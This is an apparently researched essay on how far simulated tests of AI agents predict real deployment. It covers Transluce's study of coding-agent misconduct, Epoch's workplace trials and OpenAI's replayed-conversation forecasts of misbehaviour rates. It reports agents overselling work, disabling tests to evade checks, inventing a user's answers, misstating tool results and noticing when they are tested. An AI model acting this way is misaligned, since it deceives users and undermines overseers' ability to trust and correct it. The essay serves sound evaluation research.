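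The European Commission considers it important that official CO2 values match real emissions, because the effectiveness of its CO2 targets depends on that match. In the first meter data, for cars registered in 2021, petrol cars emitted about 24 per cent more than their official values and diesel cars about 18 per cent more. ICCT's estimate for 2022 was lower, at about 14 per cent, but came from drivers who chose to record their fuel on a German website. According to Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*, the carmakers' association ACEA had objected that such data was "not fully representative". Field measurements can therefore also misrepresent real use if the people who supply them differ from other users.

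Plug-in hybrids, which have an engine and a battery charged from the mains, have a far larger gap. In its 2026 report, ICCT used meter data from about 8 million cars registered between 2021 and 2023. Plug-in hybrids emitted about five times as much CO2 on the road as their official values, according to newmobility.news' *ICCT PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions* (2026). In 2021 they emitted 3.65 times the official value. EVMagz reports that ICCT blames the gap mainly on an overestimate of how often people drive on electricity.

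Suppose, as a simplification, that a hybrid emits 150 grams per kilometre with its engine running and nothing on battery power. If regulators assume that drivers cover 80 per cent of their distance on the battery, the official value is 30 grams. If drivers manage only 30 per cent, the car emits 105 grams, or 3.5 times as much. The whole error comes from the assumption about drivers, so it would occur even if the laboratory measured the engine perfectly. Europe corrected the assumption in 2025, but Peter Mock of ICCT told newmobility.news that the official values were still inaccurate.

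### Coding agents at work

AI developers can also examine records of real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from staff at Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study.

Zhang looked for two kinds of misconduct by agents. *Overselling* is making work sound more complete or better tested than the record supports. *Monitor evasion* is weakening a check on the agent's work without permission, for example by disabling a test. A case counted as severe if the misconduct was blatant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into production.

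A language model, Claude Opus 5, judged each session by detailed written rules. The researchers tried the rules on 100 random sessions, read the cases that the judge called severe, and rewrote the rules where they disagreed with the judge. For every severe case, they then had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue that the agent had done nothing wrong and decide whether the judgment should stand.

| Misconduct | Public sessions, all cases | Public sessions, severe | Transluce's sessions, all cases | Transluce's sessions, severe |
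|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

In one real session, an agent had to interview its user about the design of some software, but its tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented an answer each time and saved these as the user's decisions. A simulated test would have revealed this only if its designer had thought to break the tool in the same way.

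The headline rate of about 2 per cent applies only to the public sessions. One user's sessions accounted for 41 of the roughly 95 severe cases of monitor evasion there, and without those cases the rate would be about 1 per cent. Transluce suggests that this user's strict rules for reviewing code gave the agents more checks to evade. The rate therefore depends heavily on who is using the agents, and a company with different habits could not assume that 2 per cent applied to its own agents.

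The rates could also be too low. The researchers focused on avoiding false accusations in severe cases, and they found omissions, such as a review that an agent never started, harder to detect than false statements. They often could not see the full code, so they could not tell how much a skipped test mattered. Some users seemed content for an agent to bypass the usual checks, so it is hard to judge whether the agent acted without permission. Records of real use show what an agent did, but they may not contain enough information for someone to judge whether it was wrong.

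### Benchmark scores and office work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a first round in October, which covered tasks such as designing graphics and planning research. Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to human colleagues, and a score of 100 per cent meant Epoch could hand the task to the model. The round had 11 tasks and six models, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 65 per cent each.

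Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, but on Epoch's own work GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Fable 5.2. A manager choosing between them by the index would have had no reason to expect that gap.

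The 17 points show that the index misses abilities that matter at Epoch, though they are not a sim-to-real gap in the usual sense, because the index and the staff's grades measure different things. One such ability is noticing mistakes in an experiment, which a benchmark with a fixed answer key would rarely test. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra reported this as a finding about the models.

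Epoch's test is closer to deployment than a benchmark is, but it is not deployment. The staff chose the tasks, which all come from one small organisation. With about a dozen tasks, a few unusual results could account for much of a 17-point difference. The grading is the most realistic part, since the graders are the people who would accept or reject the same work from a colleague.

Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, uses the sim-to-real gap to explain why AI has changed programming and mathematics more than other professions. A robot can learn to walk in simulation because the floor doesn't react to it. Hammering is harder to learn that way, because small errors in the simulated forces between hand and hammer can lead the robot to learn a technique that fails in reality. In Lee's view, programming and mathematics resemble walking,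 because exact rules determine what a program does and whether a proof is valid. Most office work involves other people, whom developers cannot simulate well, so Lee doubts that AI will cause massive disruption in other professions by 2028.

Lee's argument concerns training, but it also suggests where evaluators most need real measurements. A simulated test of whether a program gives the right output may need little checking against real use, while a test of whether an agent handles a dispute between colleagues would need much more. But the Transluce study complicates this division because it found misconduct in programming, where Lee considers the gap very small. Exact rules determine whether code runs, but not whether the user has approved a change or would want to know about a deleted test.

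Hong and colleagues offer another explanation for AI's limited economic effect. A manager cannot use work that is 65 per cent correct until someone has found and fixed the mistakes, so models may save little labour until their work fully meets the standard. Once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, Epoch partly automated that task and removed it from the test. Hong and colleagues' explanation does not require a gap between simulation and reality, because a model could score 65 per cent in both. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to measure the gap in each profession, but Lee's evidence consists mainly of examples.

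### Harm, repetition and missing conditions

The main objection to the fourth view is that real measurements come after people have faced the risk. Volkswagen's cars had been on American roads for years before anyone measured the excess emissions. Testing with live connections can also put people at risk, as the UK AI Security Institute found when its hacking exercise reached real people. An evaluator cannot wait for enough real cases to calculate a rate if the system might cause a catastrophe.

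Real use is also hard to repeat. Transluce warns against using its figures to compare models, because people gave the models different tasks. The overselling analysis included 3,741 sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and only 46 with Opus 4.7. Transluce says a fair comparison would require replaying the same tasks with each model, and it hopes its findings will encourage others to build realistic environments for this.

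Some important conditions may never occur while evaluators are watching. The F-35, a US fighter aircraft, must survive attacks by many modern air-defence systems at once. Commanders can test it on open-air ranges, where real aircraft fly against ground equipment that imitates enemy radar, but the ranges lack the newest threats and cannot present enough of them together. In *Joint Simulation Environment*, Smith (2018) told a defence conference that the military could not carry out a significant share of the required tests on the ranges.

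The US military therefore built the Joint Simulation Environment, in which pilots fly a simulated F-35 that runs the aircraft's own software. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, called it the only adequate place to evaluate the aircraft apart from combat with a comparably equipped enemy. According to DOT&E, the test plan required 64 simulated missions, which made up the final 42 per cent of the required mission trials. Of these, 11 covered defence against enemy aircraft, 22 covered defence against cruise missiles, and 31 covered a combination of attacks on aircraft, ground targets and air defences.

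The simulator was already more than three years late in 2020, and pilots did not fly the missions until September 2023. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* reports that the programme certified the simulator for the trials with 65 known deficiencies against its requirements. The simulator also needs to be revalidated as the aircraft changes. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* gives fiscal year 2027 as the planned date for accrediting it with the next version of the aircraft's software.

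A supporter of the fourth view can point out that nobody has real data on an F-35 in such a dense battle, so nobody has confirmed the simulator's accuracy where the military needs it most. Engineers can compare the simulator with range flights, but they then have to assume that it stays accurate against more threats. This is a fair reason to treat the results with caution, but the simulated missions are still worth running because the alternative is to learn about the aircraft's weaknesses in a war.

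Flights on the range lack the hostile conditions that the simulator provides, but they can still reveal faults that nobody thought to simulate. In fiscal year 2025, test teams flying unfinished versions of the new software wrote 17 deficiency reports, six of them in the most severe category. Many of the deficiencies were in functions that had worked in earlier versions.

### Shadow running and staged release

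Developers can collect some evidence from real use before they give a new system full control. In *shadow running*, the new system receives live inputs alongside the existing one, but its decisions have no effect. The shop could send each customer's message to both a human clerk and the new refund agent, deliver only the clerk's reply, and record what the agent would have written. If the two disagree in 100 of 1,000 cases, staff can review those 100 and decide which was right. They should also check some cases where the two agreed, since both could have made the same mistake.

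Shadow running gives the agent real customers and current records without letting it pay anyone. But, as with replay, the shop never learns how the customer would have answered the agent. The shop also has to block the agent's payments or make up responses to them, which brings back part of the simulation. Of the four elements, shadow running mainly improves observation and reveals little about transitions.

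In a *staged release*, the developer lets the new system act for a small share of users first and expands its use if the results are good. This does show how customers and banks respond. If the shop assigns customers to the old or new agent at random, both agents face the same mix of requests on the same days, which largely solves the problem of comparing them. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in failures from 20 to 15 per cent, the shop needs about 900 conversations with each agent. With 5,000 requests a month split equally, that takes about 11 days.

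Rare harms take much longer to appear. Suppose the shop gives the new agent a tenth of its requests and sees no serious incident among the first 500. The true rate could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If an incident happens in 40 of every 100,000 conversations, the shop would need about 7,500 conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. That would take 15 months at 500 conversations a month, and three incidents would occur on average in that time. A small first stage limits how many more incidents happen while staff notice the problem and withdraw the agent, though it cannot prevent the first one.

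A large AI company collects conversations much faster. OpenAI said in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model would go to some organisations first and to all paying ChatGPT users within days. Even a few days of use by large organisations may produce enough conversations for rare failures to occur. Someone still has to recognise them, and some harms take longer to come to light, such as a security flaw in code that nobody exploits until months later. The first organisations may also use the model differently from the public, so a low failure rate among them does not guarantee a low one after general release.

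## Where simulated and real settings differ, and which differences can be removed

Before releasing the refund agent to even a few customers, the shop can make its test more faithful by removing differences between the test and real use. How much a difference matters depends on how often it arises and how much worse the agent does then. If 20 per cent of customers write in Chinese and the agent fails 15 percentage points more often with them than with English-speaking customers, an English-only test overstates the agent's success rate by 3 percentage points.

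Researchers have mostly measured how far scores fall when they add disturbances to a clean benchmark. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 199 short tool-use tasks with 22 disturbances, each linked to a bug report from real agent software or to a published study. *AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) added disturbances to 116 tasks on an emulated Android phone, and all eight agents lost between 13 and 36 points.

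### Observation: clean requests and complete records

In the shop's test, customers write clear English and every order record is complete. In real use, a courier may not have recorded a delivery yet, so the agent may refuse a refund for a lamp still listed as in transit.

Typing errors matter less than one might expect. In AgentRobustBench, typing errors and rewordings cost every model less than 5 points on average, which is within the margin of error for 199 tasks. A change of language costs far more. Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Execution*, translated the requests in an English tool-calling benchmark into Chinese, Hindi and Igbo, a Nigerian language that is scarce in training data. The tools still accepted only English. Liu and colleagues list the error rates:

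| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |

Most of the extra errors in Chinese and Hindi occur when the model interprets the request correctly and picks the right tool, but copies a word from the request into a field that accepts only English. The refund agent might give the refund reason as the Chinese word for "damaged", and the payment system would reject it. When Luo and colleagues translated everything except the words that belonged in such fields, errors fell, in some cases to the English level or below. Models seldom copied Igbo words, which helps explain the lower error rates in that column, but they misinterpreted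 Igbo requests more often.

The table probably overstates how often real customers would be affected, because the benchmark requires an exact match with its answer key. The researchers accepted translations of "queen-size bed" that meant only "a large bed", but marked a model wrong if it didn't recover the original phrase. Under this rule, even paraphrasing the English requests raised the error rate substantially.

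An evaluator can remove this difference by including requests in the customers' languages, but making the agent handle them well is harder. Luo and colleagues tried telling models to fill in fields in English, translating the request first, and translating the field values afterwards. All three methods reduced the copying of Chinese and Hindi words, but none brought performance back to the English level. Training may work better. In *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning a model on suitable examples substantially improved both the language of its field values and the accuracy of its calls.

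The language of tool descriptions also affects how well agents perform. *SEATauBench* (2026) adapts tests of customer-service agents to Southeast Asian languages. Average success fell from 68 per cent with English tool descriptions to 55 per cent with descriptions in five languages, and most of the fall came when the second language was added.

Changes in the interface's appearance also cause errors for agents that read a screen. In AndroidReality, changes such as larger text or a rotated screen caused the largest and most uniform losses. The agents often tapped where a button would have been in the usual layout, missed, and tapped the same place again. The small effect of typing errors is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will handle other changes in what it observes.

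### Action: distinct tools and instant execution

The shop's test has one refund function, but in real use the payment company might supply a second one with the same name that expects a payment number instead of an order number. If the agent confuses them, the refund fails or goes to the wrong person. One of the bug reports behind AgentRobustBench describes how OpenAI's software for building agents froze when two servers offered tools with the same name. In the benchmark, duplicate or redundant tools typically lowered models' scores by 10 to 20 points, though at least one larger model's score did not drop. The shop can remove this difference by copying the full list of tools from its live system into the test.

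Delays and lost actions caused the smallest drops in performance for most agents in AndroidReality, because an agent that sees no change on the screen usually repeats its last action. But in the shop, if the payment company is slow to confirm a refund and the agent repeats the request, the customer may receive the money twice. A test would reveal this only if it included delays and the grader checked for a second payment.

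### Transition: reliable services and nobody else at work

In the shop's test, every payment succeeds and only the agent changes orders. In real use, the payment company may send the money but fail to return a confirmation. A clerk may also refund an order by phone while the agent is still discussing it with the customer, so the record the agent read is out of date.

To measure the effect of service failures, Zhou and colleagues intercepted each model's first tool call, returned an error such as a timeout or a refused login, and let the model try again. Accuracy fell by roughly 30 points on average. One small model failed in 808 of these cases. It gave up without another call in 47 per cent of those failures, often suggesting that the user try later, and made a wrong call in nearly all the rest.

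The researchers put an error in every task, so the 30-point drop is not an estimate of the sim-to-real gap. If 3 per cent of real calls fail and a task needs one call, the same weakness lowers the success rate by about 1 point. But if a task needs 20 calls and failures are independent, 46 per cent of tasks will have at least one failed call (1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46). Williams and colleagues note that a typical session with a coding agent can involve hundreds of calls, so even a low failure rate can matter a great deal.

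Williams and colleagues report that unexpected tool failures often lead agents to misbehave. For example, in one session Transluce found, an agent's tool for asking the user questions was broken, and the agent made up the user's answers.

Errors may make real use look like a test. A commenter on the forum version of Williams and colleagues' work says that models sometimes mention being evaluated when a tool fails or when someone has edited a file since the model last read it. The commenter believes this is why models suspected a test less often in replays without a tool simulator than in real use.

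An evaluator can add common failures to a simulation at the rate found in the live system's logs. Changes made by other people are harder to add realistically, because people respond to what the agent does. For example, a clerk who changes a customer's order might have left it alone if the agent had answered the customer sooner.

### Reward: unmeasured cost and unseen harm

The shop's grader checks only the final database, so it would pass an agent that paid the right refund but used an unnecessarily expensive service to do it or told the customer someone else's address.

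Liu and colleagues argue that agents tend to be optimised for accuracy at the expense of speed and cost, and results from AgentRobustBench provide some support for this. The benchmark added tools with names ending in words such as "Budget" or "Fast" and with misleading information about cost or response time in their descriptions. Models often chose a tool whose name suggested efficiency even though its description listed a higher cost, and accuracy fell by about 40 points, the largest loss in the study.

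The benchmark classes this as a reward disturbance, but it changes what the agent reads, not how the answer is scored. It is therefore evidence that models judge cost badly, but it does not measure how much a test misses by ignoring cost.

The shop can record the fees and time that the score leaves out and add them to it. It can also have another grader check the conversation for disclosed addresses. But it can only check for harms that someone has thought of and that leave a trace in the record. If a customer accepts a wrongly reduced refund without complaint and never returns, the conversation may look like a success to every grader.

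### Comparing the sources

The next table shows how many percentage points three models lost in AgentRobustBench. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B are a smaller and a larger version of the same open model, and o4-mini is an OpenAI model.

| Disturbance | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors and rewording | 1.9 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Duplicate or redundant tools | 17.1 | 10.4 | 15.7 |
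| Misleading cost or speed information | 40.9 | 36.6 | 32.6 |
| Errors from tools | 29.3 | 37.7 | 27.6 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points. The larger Qwen model did better on the undisturbed tasks but lost more when tools returned errors, and size did not reliably help in the other model families either. All of these models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026, which may lose much less.

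*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) ranks the sources differently. In its 15,456 cases on seven models, disturbed tool outputs caused the most trouble. The two benchmarks contain different faults and group them differently, so the shop can't tell from either ranking which difference to fix first. It needs its own logs to see how often each fault occurs.

Training can make an agent less sensitive to differences that remain in the test. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model on disturbed tasks that included no tool errors. Its loss from tool errors was 23.1 points, compared with 31.5 for a version trained on clean tasks. It gave up in about 140 fewer cases than that version but made about 34 more wrong calls. This could be a poor trade for a refund agent, because a wrong call may move money and giving up does not.

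### The containment dilemma

Many of these differences would disappear if the shop connected the test to its live systems. The agent would then use the real payment company, see current stock and handle orders that clerks were changing. But it could also pay out real money by mistake, which is the harm the test is meant to predict. Cutting the sandbox off from live systems prevents this, but someone then has to supply the missing responses and may get them wrong.

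Williams and colleagues describe this dilemma for coding agents. Rebuilding every outside system as it was during a session can be infeasible, but an unreleased model with live access might leak private information or damage the company's code. The UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise with Claude Mythos 5 shows that this danger is real.

Read-only access to live systems is a compromise, because the agent can look things up but not change them. Read-only requests can still leak data, for example when a web search contains a customer's card number. Read-only access also becomes inconsistent once the agent tries to act. If the agent issues a simulated refund and then checks the order, the live system will show no refund. A simulator has to record the simulated refund and adjust every later response that depends on it.

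### OpenAI's tool simulator

Williams and colleagues tested how far engineering can reduce the differences between simulated and real settings. They took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex, the company's coding agent, and for which the researchers had the complete state of the code. They kept everything before the final turn of each session and had a newer model, GPT-5.5, complete that turn in place of GPT-5.4. A turn can include many tool calls, and GPT-5.4 simulated the tools' responses.

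The simulator had four aids:

| Aid | How it helps | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The original session | An identical call gets the identical result, including any failure, and a similar call gets a plausible variation | The new model may take a very different path |
| The code as it stood at the time, in a container | The simulator can run commands and return their actual results | Some commands need the network or other outside systems |
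| A database of past tool calls and responses | The simulator can see what a given tool's responses usually look like | A typical response may be wrong for this session |
| Read-only access to network services | The simulator can look up what a service would probably have returned | The service may have changed since the session, and the agent's own changes never reach it |

With the second aid, the simulator can run a program's tests when the agent does, so the setting is partly real software rather than entirely simulated, and the language model has less to make up.

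The researchers then gave a discriminator, also based on GPT-5.4, the shared beginning of a session and two versions of the final turn in random order, and asked it to identify the real one. Without the aids, it mistook the simulated version for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5 per cent of the time, close to chance. Each aid appeared to help by itself, and the benefits added up.

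This is a large improvement, but it does not show that the two kinds of record are indistinguishable. Over eight rounds, agents improved the simulator's and the discriminator's instructions in turn. The final simulator may therefore be especially good at fooling this discriminator, and a different discriminator might still tell the two kinds of record apart.

The simulator and discriminator also use the same model, so they may share the same errors. For example, GPT-5.4 as the simulator may add a line number to an error message that doesn't have one in reality, and as the discriminator may then classify that message as real. An average accuracy near 50 per cent can also hide differences between kinds of session. A discriminator that was always right about sessions with web searches and always wrong about an equal number without them would score 50 per cent, even though simulated and real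 records differed detectably in both groups.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions with the tool simulator, its rates of misbehaviour were "just about" within the error bars of the real ones. This comparison of behaviour is more directly useful to an evaluator than a discriminator's output, but it covers the easiest case. A model that replays its own session is likely to make many of the same calls, for which the simulator already has the real answers. The original session would be less useful for simulating a new model that behaves very differently.

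### What yields to effort

The easiest differences to remove are those that exist before the agent acts. The shop can sample real requests in every language its customers use, copy its list of tools, and take a snapshot of its order records with the gaps left in. Differences in the software that runs the model are also in this group. Williams and colleagues suspect that much of their forecast error arose because they generated replies with a different system from the one used in production, a mismatch they have since corrected.

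A simulation can also reproduce common service failures if the logs show how often they happen, and cost once someone records it. It can reproduce outside services in part, as OpenAI's results show, and most easily where an agent's calls resemble recorded ones.

Differences that depend on the agent's own actions have so far been hard to remove. No log contains the payment company's response to a request nobody has sent, or a clerk's reaction to a mistake no earlier agent has made. A simulator has to infer these responses, and its inferences are least reliable when the agent does something new. Simulated customers have the same weakness. Harm that leaves no trace in the record is hard to address for a different reason. Even with a better simulator, the grader would have nothing to examine.

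Reproducing combinations of faults is another unsolved problem. AndroidReality normally adds one disturbance at a time so that its designers can tell which one caused a failure. In real use, an outage at the payment company might cause timeouts, half-finished refunds and a rush of angry messages within the same hour. Liu and colleagues say the most important open problem in this kind of benchmarking is building tests that reproduce such linked faults. Li and colleagues' survey of agent environments finds more generally that methods for checking whether an environment works correctly are well established, but methods for checking its fidelity are still underdeveloped.

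## Can replayed real conversations forecast how often a model misbehaves?

Replay removes several of these differences because everything before the model's reply comes from real use. Williams and colleagues tested whether this method, which they call deployment simulation, could forecast how often a new OpenAI model would misbehave. They compared their forecasts with rates measured after release.

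### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose the online shop wants to replace its refund agent with a new one. Its engineers would follow five steps:

1. They draw a random sample of the old agent's conversations, cut each one off after a customer's message, and discard the rest.
2. The new agent writes the next reply.
3. An auditing program searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
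4. A grading program with fixed instructions counts each kind of misbehaviour on the list. If 300 of 10,000 replies promise too large a refund, the forecast is 3 per cent.
5. After release, the same grading program counts the same misbehaviour in the new agent's real conversations.

The method stops after one reply, so it doesn't need a simulated customer. Williams and colleagues tried simulating more turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

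The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded conversations from Enterprise accounts and OpenAI staff, conversations with attached files, and requests from software that calls the models directly. The results therefore apply to ordinary chat, and much less to agents that companies build on these models.

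The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a tool call or claiming to have finished work that isn't done. GPT-5 graded every reply, and for these nine it also read the reasoning the model wrote before replying.

### What the forecasts had to beat

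The simplest forecast is that a new model will misbehave as often as the last one. Replay is worth the effort only if it predicts more accurately than this no-change forecast.

OpenAI also has an existing safety test, made up of difficult prompts from real use that led earlier models to misbehave. It covers nine of the harmful-content categories. Models fail these prompts far more often than they misbehave in ordinary use, so Williams and colleagues converted the failures into a forecast with a formula for each category:

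log q = α log x + β

Here x is the share of difficult prompts that a model fails, q is its real rate of misbehaviour, and α and β are the values that best fit the three earlier models. The formula's forecasts can be far off. GPT-5.4 failed none of the difficult prompts about non-violent crime, so the formula forecast 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The real rate was 11.4, and replay had forecast 12.0.

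The researchers preregistered their GPT-5.4 study, filing their forecasts and planned tests before seeing the results, to guard against choosing a flattering analysis afterwards. They filed the first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day.

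Once they had seen the real rates, the researchers found two mistakes, both of which had flattered replay. They had miscalculated the difficult-prompt forecasts, and they had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7. The June version of the paper gives the results at each stage:

| Forecasts | Categories where replay beat no-change | p-value | Categories where replay beat difficult prompts | p-value |
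|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, blind to the outcome | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The p-value is the probability of an average advantage at least this large if replay were really no better. Replay never clearly beat the assumption that nothing would change. It did better against the difficult prompts, but Williams and colleagues do not call the final result confirmatory, because they corrected the comparison after seeing the outcome.

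### Up or down

Often a developer mainly wants to know whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. The difficult prompts cover nine categories, which gives 27 comparisons across three new releases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and the difficult prompts did so in seven. Across all 20 categories, replay correctly predicted the direction of 84 per cent of the large changes.

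Replay's lead over the difficult prompts is partly due to the extremism category. No model failed any of the difficult prompts in that category, so they predicted neither a rise nor a fall, and the researchers counted all three of these ties as misses. Without extremism, replay was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven. On the 14 smaller changes, replay was right eight times and the difficult prompts nine times, so neither was much better than chance. Only four of the 13 large changes came with GPT-5.4, the one release with blind forecasts, and replay got all four right.

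### How close the rates were

Across the 60 forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5x, meaning that half the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate, whether too high or too low.

These figures are less impressive when compared with a forecast that assumes no change. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for the no-change forecast, and both have a median error of about 1.5x. Both correlations are high mainly because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and the common ones tend to stay common.

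Individual categories show more clearly where replay helps. The rates here are per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Replay forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 | Replay error | No-change error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0x | 3.2x |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3x | 2.6x |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6x | 2.2x |
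| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7x | 1.1x |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5x | 1.2x |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0x | 2.5x |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21x | 3.2x |

GPT-5.4 misreported its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, and replay forecast the new rate almost exactly. A developer would want that kind of warning before release. Replay failed worst on what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic in its web browser while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay forecast a large fall, but the real rate more than tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

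Replay's largest errors also all made misbehavior look rarer than it was. In five of the 20 categories, it forecast less than half the actual rate, and in none did it forecast more than double.

The preregistered test scores forecasts by likelihood, which gives common behaviours more weight, so one category can decide the result. Without fabricated facts, replay would have had a better average score than the no-change forecast. The miscopied rate mattered a great deal because it was for fabricated facts, the category with the most influence.

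Williams and colleagues point out that replay had a smaller error than a no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in three of the nine that changed less. But a no-change forecast is always wrong by at least 1.5x in the first group. Nobody knows before release which group a behaviour will fall into, so a developer needs to know how often a forecast of a large change comes true. Replay forecast a change of at least 1.5x from GPT-5.2's real rates in eight categories. Five of them moved in the forecast direction, but the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking) rose when replay had forecast a fall.

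### Environment error and shifted use

A forecast can fail because the simulation handles the new model differently from the real service, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. The model and conversations in this replay match those in real use, so any remaining difference from the real rate comes from the environment or from chance. They then compared the replay with the original forecast, which differed only in that GPT-5.4 had replied to GPT-5.2's conversations.

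The two errors multiply:

forecast / real rate = (forecast / replay on own conversations) × (replay on own conversations / real rate)

Suppose the shop's new agent overpays in 8 per cent of real conversations. Replaying it on its own conversations gives a rate of 4 per cent, and replaying it on the old agent's conversations gave a forecast of 6 per cent. The environment error lowers the forecast by 2x and the error from shifted use raises it by 1.5x, so they partly cancel and the forecast is off by only 1.3x. If the engineers fixed only the environment, the error would grow to 1.5x.

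In the GPT-5.4 study, the environment was the main source of error in the worst forecasts. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5x. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by 21x, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The most likely cause is the mismatched system for generating replies, which the researchers have since corrected.

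OpenAI calls this good news because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict how people will use a new model. That is reasonable, but the 2.5x figure comes from one release, in which people used ChatGPT much as they had before. Changes in use would probably cause more error for a model that people took up for new kinds of work.

Newer conversations might reduce it. The GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January, and the researchers measured GPT-5.4's real rates from 12 to 26 March. Rates of misbehaviour also vary from week to week for the same model. In the typical category, they varied more during one model's time in service than from one model to the next, though the largest differences were between models. OpenAI was also changing its standing instructions to the models during these periods, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Williams and colleagues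 now think it might have been better to use only the most recent conversations.

A developer can't run this split before release, because the new model has no conversations of its own. It can instead replay the old model and look for a bias that the new forecast is likely to share. Replaying GPT-5.2 gave 37.6 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 56.0. Scaling up GPT-5.4's forecast in the same proportion would have raised it from 36.5 to about 54, closer to the real rate of 63.4. Correcting the forecast for sexual content the same way would have made it worse, lowering it from 92 to about 81 when the real rate was 110.

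### Finding misbehaviour nobody had listed

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only important new kind of misbehaviour the researchers know of in these releases. Their auditing program later found it in a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment, so OpenAI could have known about it before release. Prompts written to test for known problems might have missed it, because nobody had thought of it.

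Williams and colleagues say that one success with a fairly common behaviour is limited evidence. The GPT-5.4 forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 suggests how an audit could fail. That rate would produce only three or four cases in 200,000 conversations, roughly as many conversations as the researchers had from GPT-5.2. If calculator hacking had been new in GPT-5.4, the audit could easily have missed it, even though the real rate was 20 times the forecast.

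The researchers also audited about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations and found no new misbehaviour. They assumed the audit would detect any behaviour that occurred at least ten times. A behaviour with a true rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would occur about 20 times on average in a sample of that size, and fewer than ten times in only about one in 200 such samples. If the assumption holds, the audit is good evidence against new misbehaviour above that rate.

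### Public conversations and outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can't see OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the study with WildChat to find out whether public conversations could be used instead. WildChat contains chats from 2023 and 2024 by people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final reply for 100,000 of these conversations.

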